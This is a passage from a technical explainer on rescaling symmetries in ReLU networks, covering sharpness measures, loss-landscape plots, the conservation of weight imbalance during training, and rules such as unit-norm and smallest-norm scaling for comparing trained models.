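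Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by the highest loss within a small distance ε of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its norm equals ε. The neighbourhood then contains a network whose first layer is all zeros, which gives the same output for every input, so the highest loss nearby is at least that of the best constant output. In the table, (0, 10) lies within 0.1 of (0.1, 10) and has a loss of 1. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar failure for a variant of the measure that searches only a random subset of directions.

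These results show that a minimum need not be flat to generalise well, since any minimum that generalises well has an equally good copy that is arbitrarily sharp. They don't rule out a link between flatness and generalisation among the minima that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge the evidence for such a link and ask for a more careful definition of flatness. The usual reply is that their mathematics is correct but their measure of sharpness is unsuitable. If sharpness is computed relative to the size of the weights, as in the last two columns of the table, their rescaled copies are no sharper than the originals.

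### Does flatness predict anything once scale is removed?

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss over a region in which each weight may move in proportion to its own size, so a weight of 40 may move ten times as far as a weight of 4. Rescaling a network changes each weight and its permitted movement by the same factor. Every perturbed network in the new region is therefore a rescaled copy of one in the old region, with the same loss, so adaptive sharpness stays the same.

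They then trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay strengths and dropout rates (dropout randomly switches units off during training). For each sharpness measure, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on training data. The correlation is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the larger gap and −1 if it never does. It was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. The improvement was greatest where weight decay varied, with the correlation rising from −0.297 to 0.534. This fits the theory, since weight decay directly changes the size of the weights. Where dropout varied, the correlation fell from 0.102 to −0.092.

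Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, proved that adaptive sharpness is also unaffected by both free scales of a unit with batch normalisation. They then tested it on larger models, mostly transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. The results were poor:

- Among 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, test error ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. Its correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative.
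- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, sharpness did not identify the best classifiers. On drawings and other unusual images, the flatter models did worse.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed of their final training, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one test of difficult sentence pairs their error ranged from about 45 to 95 per cent.

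In a more controlled experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), flatter ones did better. Across all the residual networks, the correlations were only 0.30 and −0.36. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, with larger rates giving flatter networks. A large rate tends to help a network trained from scratch but can damage a pretrained one, so the link between flatness and test error can change sign.

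They also point out that adaptive sharpness doesn't remove the effect of output scale. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling its output weights lowers the usual classification loss without changing any predicted class. Doubling changes the network's outputs, so it isn't a rescaling symmetry, but it can still make the network look flatter. Their tests with a correction for this effect gave no better support.

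Theoretical results also give reason to doubt that one measure will work everywhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple linear model whose coefficients β are products of two sets of weights. With the scale removed, the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights corresponds to the sum of the absolute values of the β's, and the worst-case rise corresponds to the largest absolute value. The average rise predicts generalisation when few of the true coefficients are nonzero, while the worst-case rise suits cases where most are. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They prove that the flattest solutions generalise in some settings, and find flattest solutions that don't in others.

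Newer sharpness measures have limits too. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly curvature is spread across directions, one layer at a time, and report a strong and consistent correlation with generalisation. Multiplying a whole layer by one factor scales all its curvatures equally, which leaves the measure unchanged. Using different factors for different units changes the curvatures' proportions, so the invariance they prove doesn't extend to rescaling single units. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. The exact measure is invariant, but the experiments use an estimate of it. When the researchers rescaled layers without changing the function, ordinary sharpness rose dramatically, and the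 estimate changed much less but did not stay constant.

Cheng and colleagues give the most favourable recent evidence. They combine scale-adjusted sharpness with a measure of the model's complexity. When one model in a pair is lower on both, the theory predicts that it has the smaller generalisation gap, and they count how often this prediction fails. For an 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation, with the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, it failed for 49.5 per cent of such pairs when they measured sharpness by curvature at the minimum. It failed for only 3.4 per cent when they instead perturbed the weights by a large amount, typically half of each weight's size.

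The norm of the weights is itself a raw measure, and it worked poorly when Cheng and colleagues pooled models of four architectures. With sharpness measured at the large scale, the failure rate was 29.9 per cent. It fell to 2.1 per cent when they replaced the norm with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which no rescaling can change. Within a single architecture trained with weight decay, the two complexity measures did about equally well. For a wide residual network without batch normalisation, even the better combinations of measures failed for about 30 per cent of pairs.

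These findings conflict less with those of Andriushchenko and colleagues than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues predict the gap between test loss and training loss, while Andriushchenko and colleagues focus on the share of wrong answers. Larger outputs make a network more confident, and a confident wrong answer adds a lot to the test loss. Output size may therefore predict the gap partly because it measures confidence, which is a poor guide to how often the network is wrong. Removing the scale is necessary for a fair test of the flatness idea, but the results so far don't establish that flatness predicts accuracy in general.

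### Loss plots of small- and large-batch networks

Dinh and colleagues constructed their misleading networks by hand. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in networks produced by ordinary training. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192 (16.4 per cent of the training set). They then plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions, with the small-batch network at 0 and the large-batch network at 1.

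Without weight decay, the small-batch solution sat in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one, as expected if flatter minima generalise better. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter. The small-batch network had the lower test error in both cases, so apparent flatness did not reliably predict generalisation.

The reversal came from the size of the weights. An epoch contains about 390 weight updates with batches of 128 and about six with batches of 8,192. Li and colleagues trained both networks for the same number of epochs, so the small-batch network had far more updates. Without weight decay, the extra updates made its weights larger than the large-batch network's, but with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every update, they made them smaller. The network with smaller weights looked sharper in each case, even though batch normalisation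 meant that the size of the weights did not affect the function.

Their remedy, filter normalisation, is a way of scaling the directions in which they plot the loss. Starting from a trained network with weights θ, they draw a random direction d and plot the loss at θ + αd for a range of α. Before plotting, they adjust the part of d that belongs to each unit's incoming weights so that it has the same norm as those weights:

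d_j ← (d_j / ‖d_j‖) · ‖θ_j‖,

where j stands for one unit. Unit 1 has incoming weights of norm 5 in network A and 50 in network B. A random direction (0.6, −0.8) becomes (3, −4) for A and (30, −40) for B, and a step of 0.1 changes each set of incoming weights by a tenth of its length.

Plots with these directions showed much smaller differences between the two batch sizes. The large-batch solutions were slightly sharper and had higher test error, so sharpness and error now agreed. Scaling whole layers instead of single units was less accurate, and in one case gave a flatter curve to the network with the worse test error. Li and colleagues reported the same misleading comparison for a 56-layer residual network. Its test errors in per cent were:

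| Optimiser and batch size | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 128 | 8.26 | 5.89 |
| SGD, 4,096 | 13.93 | 10.59 |
| Adam, 128 | 9.55 | 7.67 |
| Adam, 4,096 | 14.30 | 12.36 |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is ordinary gradient descent on batches of data. The smaller batch gave the lower error in every comparison.

Kwon and colleagues later described this scaling as a version of their own adjustment, and offered their proof as the theory that Li and colleagues had lacked. The scaling fully cancels a factor common to all of a unit's incoming weights, which was the main source of trouble in the batch-normalised networks. It does not cancel unequal factors on the units in the layer before. The output unit has incoming weights (1, 2) in network A and (0.1, 2) in B, with norms 2.24 and 2.00. If the random direction points equally along both weights, a step of 0.1 changes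 A's output at input (1, 1) by about 1.3 and B's by about 10, because unit 1 outputs 70 in B and only 7 in A. B therefore still looks much sharper than A. Scaling each weight's change by that weight's own size, as in the element-wise form of adaptive sharpness, removes this difference too.

*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that, for some networks, layer outputs grew uncontrollably along the plotted directions even with filter-wise scaling. The scaling limits how far the weights move, but it doesn't limit how large the outputs can become.

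## Do trained networks really end up at different scales?

Network B did not come from training, and Dinh and colleagues rescaled their misleading minima by hand. If ordinary training always arrived at much the same scales, raw distances would be more reliable than these examples suggest, and rescaling would matter only when somebody did it on purpose. Networks with batch normalisation can end up at different scales, because the length of batch-normalised weights depends on the learning rate and the weight decay. For plain ReLU units, whether the scales differ depends on how training divides a unit's scale between its incoming and outgoing weights.

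### What very small steps preserve

Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights move continuously against the gradient. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights w (bias included) and outgoing weights v. The loss L(aw, v/a) is the same for every a > 0. Differentiating with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives

w·∇_w L − v·∇_v L = 0.

Under gradient flow, ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·∇_w L and ‖v‖² at the rate −2v·∇_v L. The two rates are equal, so the difference

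D = ‖w‖² − ‖v‖²

stays constant throughout training. D is the unit's imbalance. Unit 1 of network A shows the cancellation. At x = (1, 1), the gradient of the output is (1, 1) for its incoming weights and 7 for its outgoing weight, and 3·1 + 4·1 equals 1·7.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this conservation law for every hidden unit of a deep ReLU network, including at the kink, where the ReLU has no ordinary gradient. For convolutional networks, they proved that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers stays constant.

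The law ties the final scale to the initial one. Rescaling a unit by a changes its imbalance to a²‖w‖² − ‖v‖²/a², which increases with a, so only one rescaled copy of a network with one hidden layer has a given set of imbalances (provided no unit's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero). Unit 1 has D = 24 in network A and D = 2,499.99 in network B. If gradient flow starts with D = 0 and reaches the same function, it must end at a third copy, in which unit 1 has incoming weights (1.34, 1.79) and outgoing weight 2.24.

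Du and colleagues tested the law with finite gradient steps on a network with three layers of weights. In one run, the layers each started with a squared norm of about 0.1 and reached 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68 after 10,000 steps. The paper gives 0.14 as the largest difference between neighbouring layers, which does not fit these figures, but the layers are within about 2 per cent of each other either way. In a second run, the squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The gap between the first two layers was about 9 at the start and about 10 at the end, while the ratio between them fell from 10 to 1.2. Training preserves the difference rather than the ratio, so weights that start small and grow a lot end up nearly balanced.

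Common initialisation schemes start many layers close to balance. Kaiming initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, draws each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. If a hidden layer of 500 units feeds another layer of 500, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights both start with a squared norm of about 2. If the hidden layer instead feeds 10 output units, the outgoing squared norm is about 0.04, so D starts near 2.

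The objection therefore holds for network B, which has an imbalance that no standard initialisation would produce. But the law also means that gradient flow does not remove an existing imbalance.

### What weight decay and finite steps change

Weight decay does remove it. With decay of strength μ, gradient flow also shrinks every weight at a rate proportional to its size, so both squared norms lose an extra 2μ times their value per unit of time. The imbalance then obeys dD/dt = −2μD, and

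D(t) = D(0)·e^(−2μt).

Training drifts towards D = 0, where each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Among a network's rescaled copies, this balanced one also has the smallest total norm. Rescaling one unit by a gives it a total squared norm of a²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/a², which is lowest when the two terms are equal. For unit 1 of network A, making them equal lowers the total from 26 to 10.

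Real training takes finite steps. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the new imbalance after one step is exactly

D_new = (1 − ημ)²·D + η²(‖∇_w L‖² − ‖∇_v L‖²).

The first term is the effect of weight decay, and the second is an error that gradient flow does not have. The error can reduce extreme imbalances. In network B the gradient for unit 1's outgoing weight is 70, against (0.1, 0.1) for its incoming weights, so a step of size 0.01 along the output's gradient lowers D by 0.49, compared with only 0.005 in network A. But the error pushes towards equal gradients, which need not mean equal weights. In a long run with decay, the two effects cancel when D is roughly η(‖∇_w L‖² − ‖∇_v L‖²)/(2μ), averaged over many steps. Two models that differ only in learning rate or decay strength can therefore settle at different imbalances.

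Whether a run lasts long enough to forget its starting imbalance depends on the recipe. The time t in the exponential is roughly the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Two recipes from Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, give very different answers:

| | Small network on MNIST | 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 |
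|---|---|---|
| Epochs, batch size | 60, 64 | 75, 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.04, halved twice | 0.1, divided by 10 twice |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Momentum | none given | 0.9 |
| Estimated share of the initial imbalance left | 64 per cent | 0.002 per cent |

The estimate for the second recipe multiplies each gradient by 10 because, with momentum of 0.9, a gradient's weights over the current and later steps sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

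Momentum also weakens the conservation law, because it reuses past gradients, which satisfy the cancellation only for the weights at which they were computed. When the steps are small, the weights change little in the meantime, so the law still holds approximately.

Adaptive optimisers break the law of Du and colleagues, who left momentum and adaptive methods to future work. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so all weights move by roughly the same amount. If every weight of unit 1 in network A grows by a small amount s, D rises by about 2s(3 + 4 − 1) = 12s. Smaller steps do not help, because the change in D per step shrinks only in proportion to the step size, and the run needs more steps. The law is therefore a poor guide to the scales of a model trained with Adam, although weight decay still pulls such a model towards balance.

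### The starting scale also changes what training finds

The scale at which a network starts affects which function training reaches. Neyshabur and colleagues found that a badly rescaled starting point ruined training on MNIST.

The effect can be strong enough to stop a weight from changing sign. If a network has a single output, each hidden unit has one outgoing weight v, and the conservation law gives v² = ‖w‖² − D. When D is negative, v² can never fall below −D, so v can never pass through zero. Unit 2 of network A has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 2, so D = −3. Under gradient flow, its outgoing weight can't shrink below about 1.73. Rescaling the unit by 2 gives incoming weights (2, 0) and outgoing weight 1, with D = 3. The function is the same, but the outgoing weight can now become negative. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso,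 Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) prove that units with negative D can make the best solution unreachable, and they reproduce the failure on small constructed problems.

Scale also affects how fast a network trains. In the one-unit network f(x) = v·ReLU(wx) with positive w, only the product p = vw matters. Under gradient flow, p changes at a rate proportional to v² + w², which is 2 when (v, w) = (1, 1) and about 100 when (v, w) = (0.1, 10). In a larger network, each path from an input to an output has its own product of weights, and the path vector Φ(θ) is the list of these products. Rescaling leaves the path vector unchanged but affects how fast gradient descent updates each entry.

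Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, use this to rescale the initial weights once before ordinary training, so that gradient descent on the weights behaves as nearly as possible like gradient descent on the path vector. The rescaling needs one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) and a few rounds of adjusting each unit's scaling factor. In total, it took between 22 and 103 per cent of the time of one training epoch.

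On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks with 500 units per hidden layer reached 99 per cent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. A convolutional network also reached 80 per cent test accuracy, compared with 77 per cent from the ordinary starting point. These runs used a low learning rate of 0.001, and the advantage shrank as the learning rate rose. Part of the effect may come from a better step size, because the networks used batch normalisation, which makes a weight vector's effective learning rate depend on its length.

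Lebeurrier and colleagues also worked out that their method has little to correct when layers have equal widths and standard initialisation, because the factors it chooses are then close to 1. The factors move away from 1 when the widths vary a lot or the initial weights are very small. In autoencoders (networks that squeeze an image through narrow layers and reconstruct it) trained on MNIST, the method helped more as the middle layers became narrower. This agrees with the calculation for the Kaiming scheme, where an imbalance appears when a wide layer feeds a narrow one.

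Normalizing the scale of trained weights before comparing models does not undo the effect of scale on training, because two runs that start from rescaling-equivalent weights can end with different functions.

### How far trained networks are from balance

If weight decay always brought a network to the smallest-norm of its rescaled copies, rescaling would leave no ambiguity between trained networks. Laurent and colleagues tested whether this happens. They proved that, apart from degenerate cases, exactly one choice of rescaling factors minimises the total squared norm (excluding biases), and they computed this minimum by convex optimisation, which the next section covers.

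They applied it to networks with 392 parameters, trained on MNIST with weight decay by the first recipe in the table. None of the trained networks had reached the smallest norm that rescaling allows, so each had infinitely many rescaled copies with the same predictions and a lower training objective, which includes the penalty on the weights. Judging by the 64 per cent estimate, one reason may be that the run was too short for its weak decay to remove the initial imbalance. Rescaling to the smallest norm also tended to raise the largest weights in the layers with the fewest parameters, so the remaining freedom to rescale affected individual layers as well as the total norm. The experiment covered only tiny networks and one recipe, and the second recipe in the table would leave far less of the starting imbalance.

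The same paper tests how much the symmetries affect comparisons between collections of networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the posterior, instead of a single setting. Laurent and colleagues approximated the posterior by training 1,000 networks independently. They then measured the distance from these networks to samples from methods that need less computation, once with the raw weights and once after scaling each unit's weights to norm 1 and sorting the units.

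For an 18-layer residual network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the correction moved the Laplace method from closest to farthest among four methods that each start from a single trained network. The Laplace method fits a bell-shaped distribution around that network. In raw weights, its distance was 5.5, against 9.1 to 9.8 for the others. After the correction, its distance was 6.1, and none of the others exceeded 5.4. The correction handles scale and order together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

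Independent runs of one training recipe should end at similar scales but with their units in unrelated orders. Laurent and colleagues prove that if the initial weights in each layer are drawn independently from one distribution, gradient descent is equally likely to reach any reordering of a solution. Rescaled copies are not equally likely, because weight decay penalises some more than others.

### Networks without the symmetries

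Another way to measure the effect of symmetries is to build networks that lack them. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, tried two designs:

- In the first design, they fix a random selection of each unit's incoming weights at constant values and train only the rest. Each unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, so swapping two units changes the function.
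- In the second, they replace the activation function by one that multiplies each unit's input by a sigmoid of a fixed random mixture of all the units' inputs.

They prove that the second design removes both the reordering and rescaling symmetries. For the first design, they prove only that it removes the reordering symmetry, but they expect its fixed weights to prevent rescaling as well.

They trained pairs of networks independently, averaged the two sets of weights, and measured how much higher the test loss of the average was than the mean loss of the pair. This is the barrier at the midpoint between the two networks. On CIFAR-10 the barriers were:

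| | Standard | Standard, after alignment | Fixed weights | New activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
| Same network, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.49 |

Removing the symmetries made the networks much easier to average, but the trained networks without symmetries were often about as far apart in weight space as standard ones. Much of the raw distance between independent runs must therefore come from something other than reordering and rescaling. Raw distance also predicts the barrier poorly, since pairs at similar distances had barriers of 2.64 and 0.03.

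The table gives only weak evidence about scale in particular. The design that provably removes rescaling lowered the barrier less than the design without such a proof, and less than alignment, which changes only the order of the units. Lim and colleagues found a better hint in a different test. They trained models to predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights, using 10,000 small standard residual networks and 10,000 with fixed weights. One predictor ignores the order of the units by construction, yet its rank correlation with the true accuracy still rose from 0.62 on the standard networks to 0.86 on those with fixed weights. Some of that improvement may come from removing the freedom to rescale, though Lim and colleagues note that other differences between the two kinds of network could also explain it.

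### Checkpoints of one model

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of an existing model, so unlike a separately trained model, it inherits that model's scales and neuron order. Fine-tuning also usually changes the weights only a little. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) measured the remaining drift through file compression. If two checkpoints differ partly by an arbitrary change of representation, undoing that change reduces the space needed to store the second as its differences from the first.

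The main test used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. This product allows more freedom than ReLU rescaling, because replacing B by BM and A by M⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Training could therefore, in principle, mix the columns of B in any way between checkpoints.

Koike-Akino took five successive checkpoints of one fine-tune, each with 196 such pairs of rank-8 matrices (B has eight columns). Keeping the first checkpoint fixed left 784 matrices M to choose. A search over all of them found 29 changes that together cut the stored history from 60,567,188 to 60,567,091 bytes, a saving of 97 bytes, or 0.00016 per cent.

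A failed search could also produce such a small number, so Koike-Akino ran a control. In a small synthetic history with deliberately scrambled bases, the best choice of M removed 3,418 of 6,162 bytes, or 55.5 per cent, so the method can find drift of this kind when it exists. The search can still miss some drift because it changes one checkpoint at a time, and a change in the middle of the sequence can make one difference smaller and the next one larger. Even so, a saving this close to zero is hard to reconcile with large drift.

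In a second test, closer to rescaling, Koike-Akino compared part of one layer of the language model Qwen3-0.6B before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Storing the difference between matching channels took 30,720 bytes, and no reordering or rescaling reduced this, so fine-tuning had kept both the order and the scale of the channels. Randomly reordering the channels of only the fine-tuned model increased the size to between 61,435 and 79,864 bytes, and halving the scale of one channel increased it to 34,819.

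Laurent and colleagues sorted each network's units by a statistic of their weights at every training step and tracked how often the order changed. In the 18-layer network, it changed often while the learning rate was high and hardly at all in the last part of training. Late checkpoints from a single run are therefore much safer to compare directly than early ones.

### Which pairs of models differ in scale

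These results suggest what to expect before comparing two saved models with the same architecture:

| Pair of models | Difference in scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, different random seeds | usually modest | similar starting imbalances and the same decay; the order of the units differs instead |
| Different initialisation, weak or no decay | can persist to the end | small gradient steps preserve the imbalance |
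| Different learning rate, batch size or decay | can be large, above all with batch normalisation | the recipe sets the length of the weights |
| Gradient descent against Adam | likely | Adam does not preserve the imbalance |
| One model rescaled after training | arbitrary | the function gives no sign of it |
| A model and its light fine-tune | very small | the fine-tune starts from the same weights |

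The last row covers most questions about what a fine-tune changed. For these, the raw difference in weights is a reasonable first measure, unless somebody has rescaled either model since they last had the same weights.

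## How can scales be fixed before a comparison?

Scale fixing replaces each network with one standard copy, chosen from its rescaled copies, and then measures the distance between standard copies. The choice of copy depends on one network at a time, so the copies can't be adjusted to bring them closer together, as A and C could when both were rescaled together. The distance between standard copies is zero only if the networks are rescaling-equivalent, and it obeys the triangle inequality.

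Two rules are common. One is to rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have norm 1, and the other is to use the rescaled copy of the network with the smallest total norm.

### Unit-norm incoming weights

Pittorino and colleagues start at the first hidden layer and treat each of its units as follows:

1. Compute the norm n of the unit's incoming weights.
2. Divide the incoming weights and the bias by n.
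3. Multiply the outgoing weights by n.

They then do the same in the next layer, using the weights already changed in step 3. Each step is a rescaling, so the hidden layers keep computing the same function.

In network A, unit 1 has incoming norm 5, so its incoming weights become (0.6, 0.8) and its outgoing weight becomes 5. In B, the norm is 50, so the incoming weights also become (0.6, 0.8) and the outgoing weight becomes 0.1 × 50 = 5. A and B now have the same weights. In C, the outgoing weight stays at 0, and the distance between A and C is 5.

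The procedure has to run from input to output because step 3 changes the next layer's norms. One pass is enough, and the result doesn't depend on which rescaled copy it starts from. If a copy has a unit's incoming weights multiplied by a and its outgoing weights v divided by a, the incoming norm is a·n instead of n. Dividing the incoming weights by this norm gives the same vector as before, and multiplying the outgoing weights by it gives (v/a)·(a·n) = v·n, which is also unchanged. The next layer therefore starts from the same weights, apart from its own units' factors, and the same argument applies to it.

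Scaling a unit's incoming weights to norm 1, and its bias by the same factor, also gives them a geometric meaning, as Kutomanov points out. The weights and bias define a boundary between the inputs that activate the unit and those that don't. After scaling, the weight vector gives the direction perpendicular to this boundary, and the absolute value of the bias is the boundary's distance from the origin. For example, weights (3, 4) with bias 10 become (0.6, 0.8) with bias 2, and the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 10 = 0 is at distance 2 from the origin. A positive bias means that the origin is on the active side (Kutomanov's paper mistakenly states the reverse).

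The output layer needs a separate decision, since no later layer can compensate for a change in its scale. Kutomanov leaves it unscaled. Pittorino and colleagues multiply the whole layer by one number so that its norm is the square root of the number of output units. This keeps the order of the outputs, and so the predicted class, provided the output biases are multiplied by the same number, but it changes the class probabilities and the loss. Two networks at distance zero after this step therefore predict the same classes but may differ in confidence. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, trains models that generate the weights of other networks, and applies the step only to classifiers. Pittorino and colleagues mostly measure error rates, which the step does not affect. When they measured the loss, they left the output layer unscaled, and their results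 were less uniform across architectures. They suspect this is because the output layers had very different norms.

Gonon and colleagues prove a useful guarantee for a variant of this form. They measure the size of a unit's incoming weights by the sum of absolute values, with the bias included. If δ is the largest difference between any two corresponding weights of the standard copies, then

‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁ ≤ (W² + min(‖Φ(θ)‖₁, ‖Φ(θ′)‖₁) · L · W) · δ.

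Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, L is the number of hidden layers, and W is the largest number of inputs to any unit, or the number of outputs if that is larger. For A and C, unit 1's outgoing weight is 7 in one copy and 0 in the other, so δ = 7. The path vectors have sums 9 and 2, and the bound is (4 + 2·1·2)·7 = 56. This is eight times the true difference of 7, but rescaling cannot make the bound any looser.

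### The smallest-norm copy

The smallest-norm copy is the balanced one. Balancing a unit means multiplying its incoming weights w by √(‖v‖/‖w‖) and dividing its outgoing weights v by the same factor. In a network with one hidden layer, doing this once per unit is enough. In A, unit 1 then has the balanced weights given earlier, (1.34, 1.79) and 2.24, and unit 2 has incoming weights (1.41, 0) and outgoing weight 1.41. Balancing B gives the same weights.

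In a deeper network, balancing one layer upsets its neighbours. *Equi-normalization*, the method of Stock and colleagues, therefore balances the hidden layers in turn, from first to last, and repeats the cycle until the weights settle. Take a chain of two hidden units with weights 4, 3 and 2 from input to output:

| | Weights | Total squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 3, 2 | 29 |
| After one cycle | 3.46, 2.63, 2.63 | 25.86 |
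| After two cycles | 3.02, 2.82, 2.82 | 25.01 |
| Limit | 2.88, 2.88, 2.88 | 24.96 |

Stock and colleagues prove that the balancing process always converges, that the limit has the smallest norm of all rescaled copies, and that it doesn't depend on the starting copy. The proof requires every hidden unit to have at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. They write each factor λ_j as e^(t_j), so the squared weight from unit i to unit j becomes w_ij²·e^(2(t_j − t_i)). The sum of the squared weights is then a sum of exponentials that curves upwards in every direction, so it has only one lowest point. Each balancing step lowers this sum, and the steps can only stop at that point. The theorem also holds if p-th powers replace squares, for any p > 0.

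They also tested the method without training, on a random network with 20 layers of 500 × 500 weights. They multiplied layer 6 by 1.2 and layer 12 by 0.8, and the cycles evened the layers out again.

Researchers used this form to measure distances before *Equi-normalization* appeared. In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) built a small network by hand, with five hidden layers of five units, and trained 320,000 networks of the same shape to imitate it. The hand-built weights included unusually large values that would have distorted distances to the trained networks, so Gamst and Walker moved every network to its smallest-norm copy and sorted each layer's units by norm. Among a million random pairs of trained networks, the closest were still about 4 apart, so no sampled pair had found the same solution. Sorting by incoming norm would not work on unit-norm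 copies, because all units in a hidden layer tie.

### Different rules give different distances

Network D is network A with unit 1's outgoing weight raised from 1 to 3. The table gives its distance from A, and those of B and C, under each rule:

| Distance from A to | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 45.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit-norm | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Unit-norm, output layer also scaled to norm 1 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
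| Smallest-norm | 0 | 3.16 | 2.31 |

Every rule removes the false difference between A and B, but the rules rank C and D differently. D is twice as far from A as C is under the unit-norm rule, but closer to A than C is under the smallest-norm rule. Both rules give correct distances between standard copies, so the networks alone don't determine whether C or D is more like A. The choice of norm also affects the result. If the sum of absolute values replaces the Euclidean norm, the unit-norm distance from A to C is 7 instead of 5.

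A formula for one hidden layer and one output shows where the disagreement comes from. Call s = ‖w‖·|v| the strength of a unit, which rescaling doesn't change. Suppose a unit has strengths s and s′ in two networks, an angle φ between its incoming weights, and outgoing weights of the same sign. Its squared distance is

- (s − s′)² + 2(1 − cos φ) in the unit-norm form;
- 2(s + s′) − 2√(ss′)·(1 + cos φ) in the smallest-norm form.

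If only the strength differs, the unit-norm distance is |s − s′| and the smallest-norm distance is √2·|√s − √s′|. The square root gives more weight to losing a unit than to strengthening it, so the smallest-norm rule puts C, where unit 1 has gone from strength 5 to 0, further from A than D, where it has gone from 5 to 15.

If two units differ only in the direction of their incoming weights, by an angle φ, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cos φ) in the unit-norm form and 2s(1 − cos φ) in the smallest-norm form, where s is the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight norms. The same change of direction therefore adds as much distance for a nearly useless unit as for an important one in the unit-norm form, but less in the smallest-norm form.

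In deep networks, the rules also differ in which layers they emphasise. In the smallest-norm form, every hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Summing the squared norms over a layer's units shows that neighbouring weight matrices have equal norms, so all the weight matrices do (ignoring biases), and a wide layer counts no more than a narrow one. Stock and colleagues also describe a weighted version, which multiplies the squared norm of layer k by a chosen number c_k before minimising the total. Setting c_k to one over the layer's number of weights equalises the average squared weight instead, so larger layers have larger norms.

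In the unit-norm form, a hidden layer of H units has squared norm H, so wide layers dominate the distance between networks. One of the networks that Pittorino and colleagues use has two hidden layers of 512 units and, for digit recognition, ten outputs. If each unit's incoming weights in one such network were at right angles to those of the matching unit in another, each hidden layer would contribute 1,024 to the squared distance and the output layer 20. When the output layer is left unscaled, it can dominate instead, because its weights are multiplied by the factors removed from all the earlier layers. For example, the chain with weights 4, 3 and 2 becomes 1, 1 and 24.

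Fixing the scales can hide where two networks differ. If only the first weight of the chain changes, from 4 to 5, the unit-norm copy changes from (1, 1, 24) to (1, 1, 30), so the whole change appears in the output layer. In the smallest-norm copy, all three weights rise from 2.88 to 3.11. A layer-by-layer table of distances between standard copies therefore doesn't show which layer's weights were edited. For a model and its light fine-tune, the raw difference locates an edit better.

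### Biases, batch normalisation and skip connections

Rescaling a unit multiplies its bias by the same factor as its incoming weights, but the norm that sets this factor can be computed with or without the bias. Pittorino and colleagues leave the bias out, as do Laurent and colleagues in the norm they minimise. For a unit with weights (3, 4) and bias 10, the norm of the weights alone is 5, so the unit-norm form has weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias 2. Including the bias gives a norm of about 11.2, and the unit-norm form then has weights (0.27, 0.36) and bias 0.89.

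Pittorino and colleagues rescale the biases but ignore them, along with the batch-norm parameters, when measuring distances, so two units with parallel boundaries in different places count as identical. Erdogan avoids this by keeping the rescaled biases as ordinary numbers beside the unit-norm weights.

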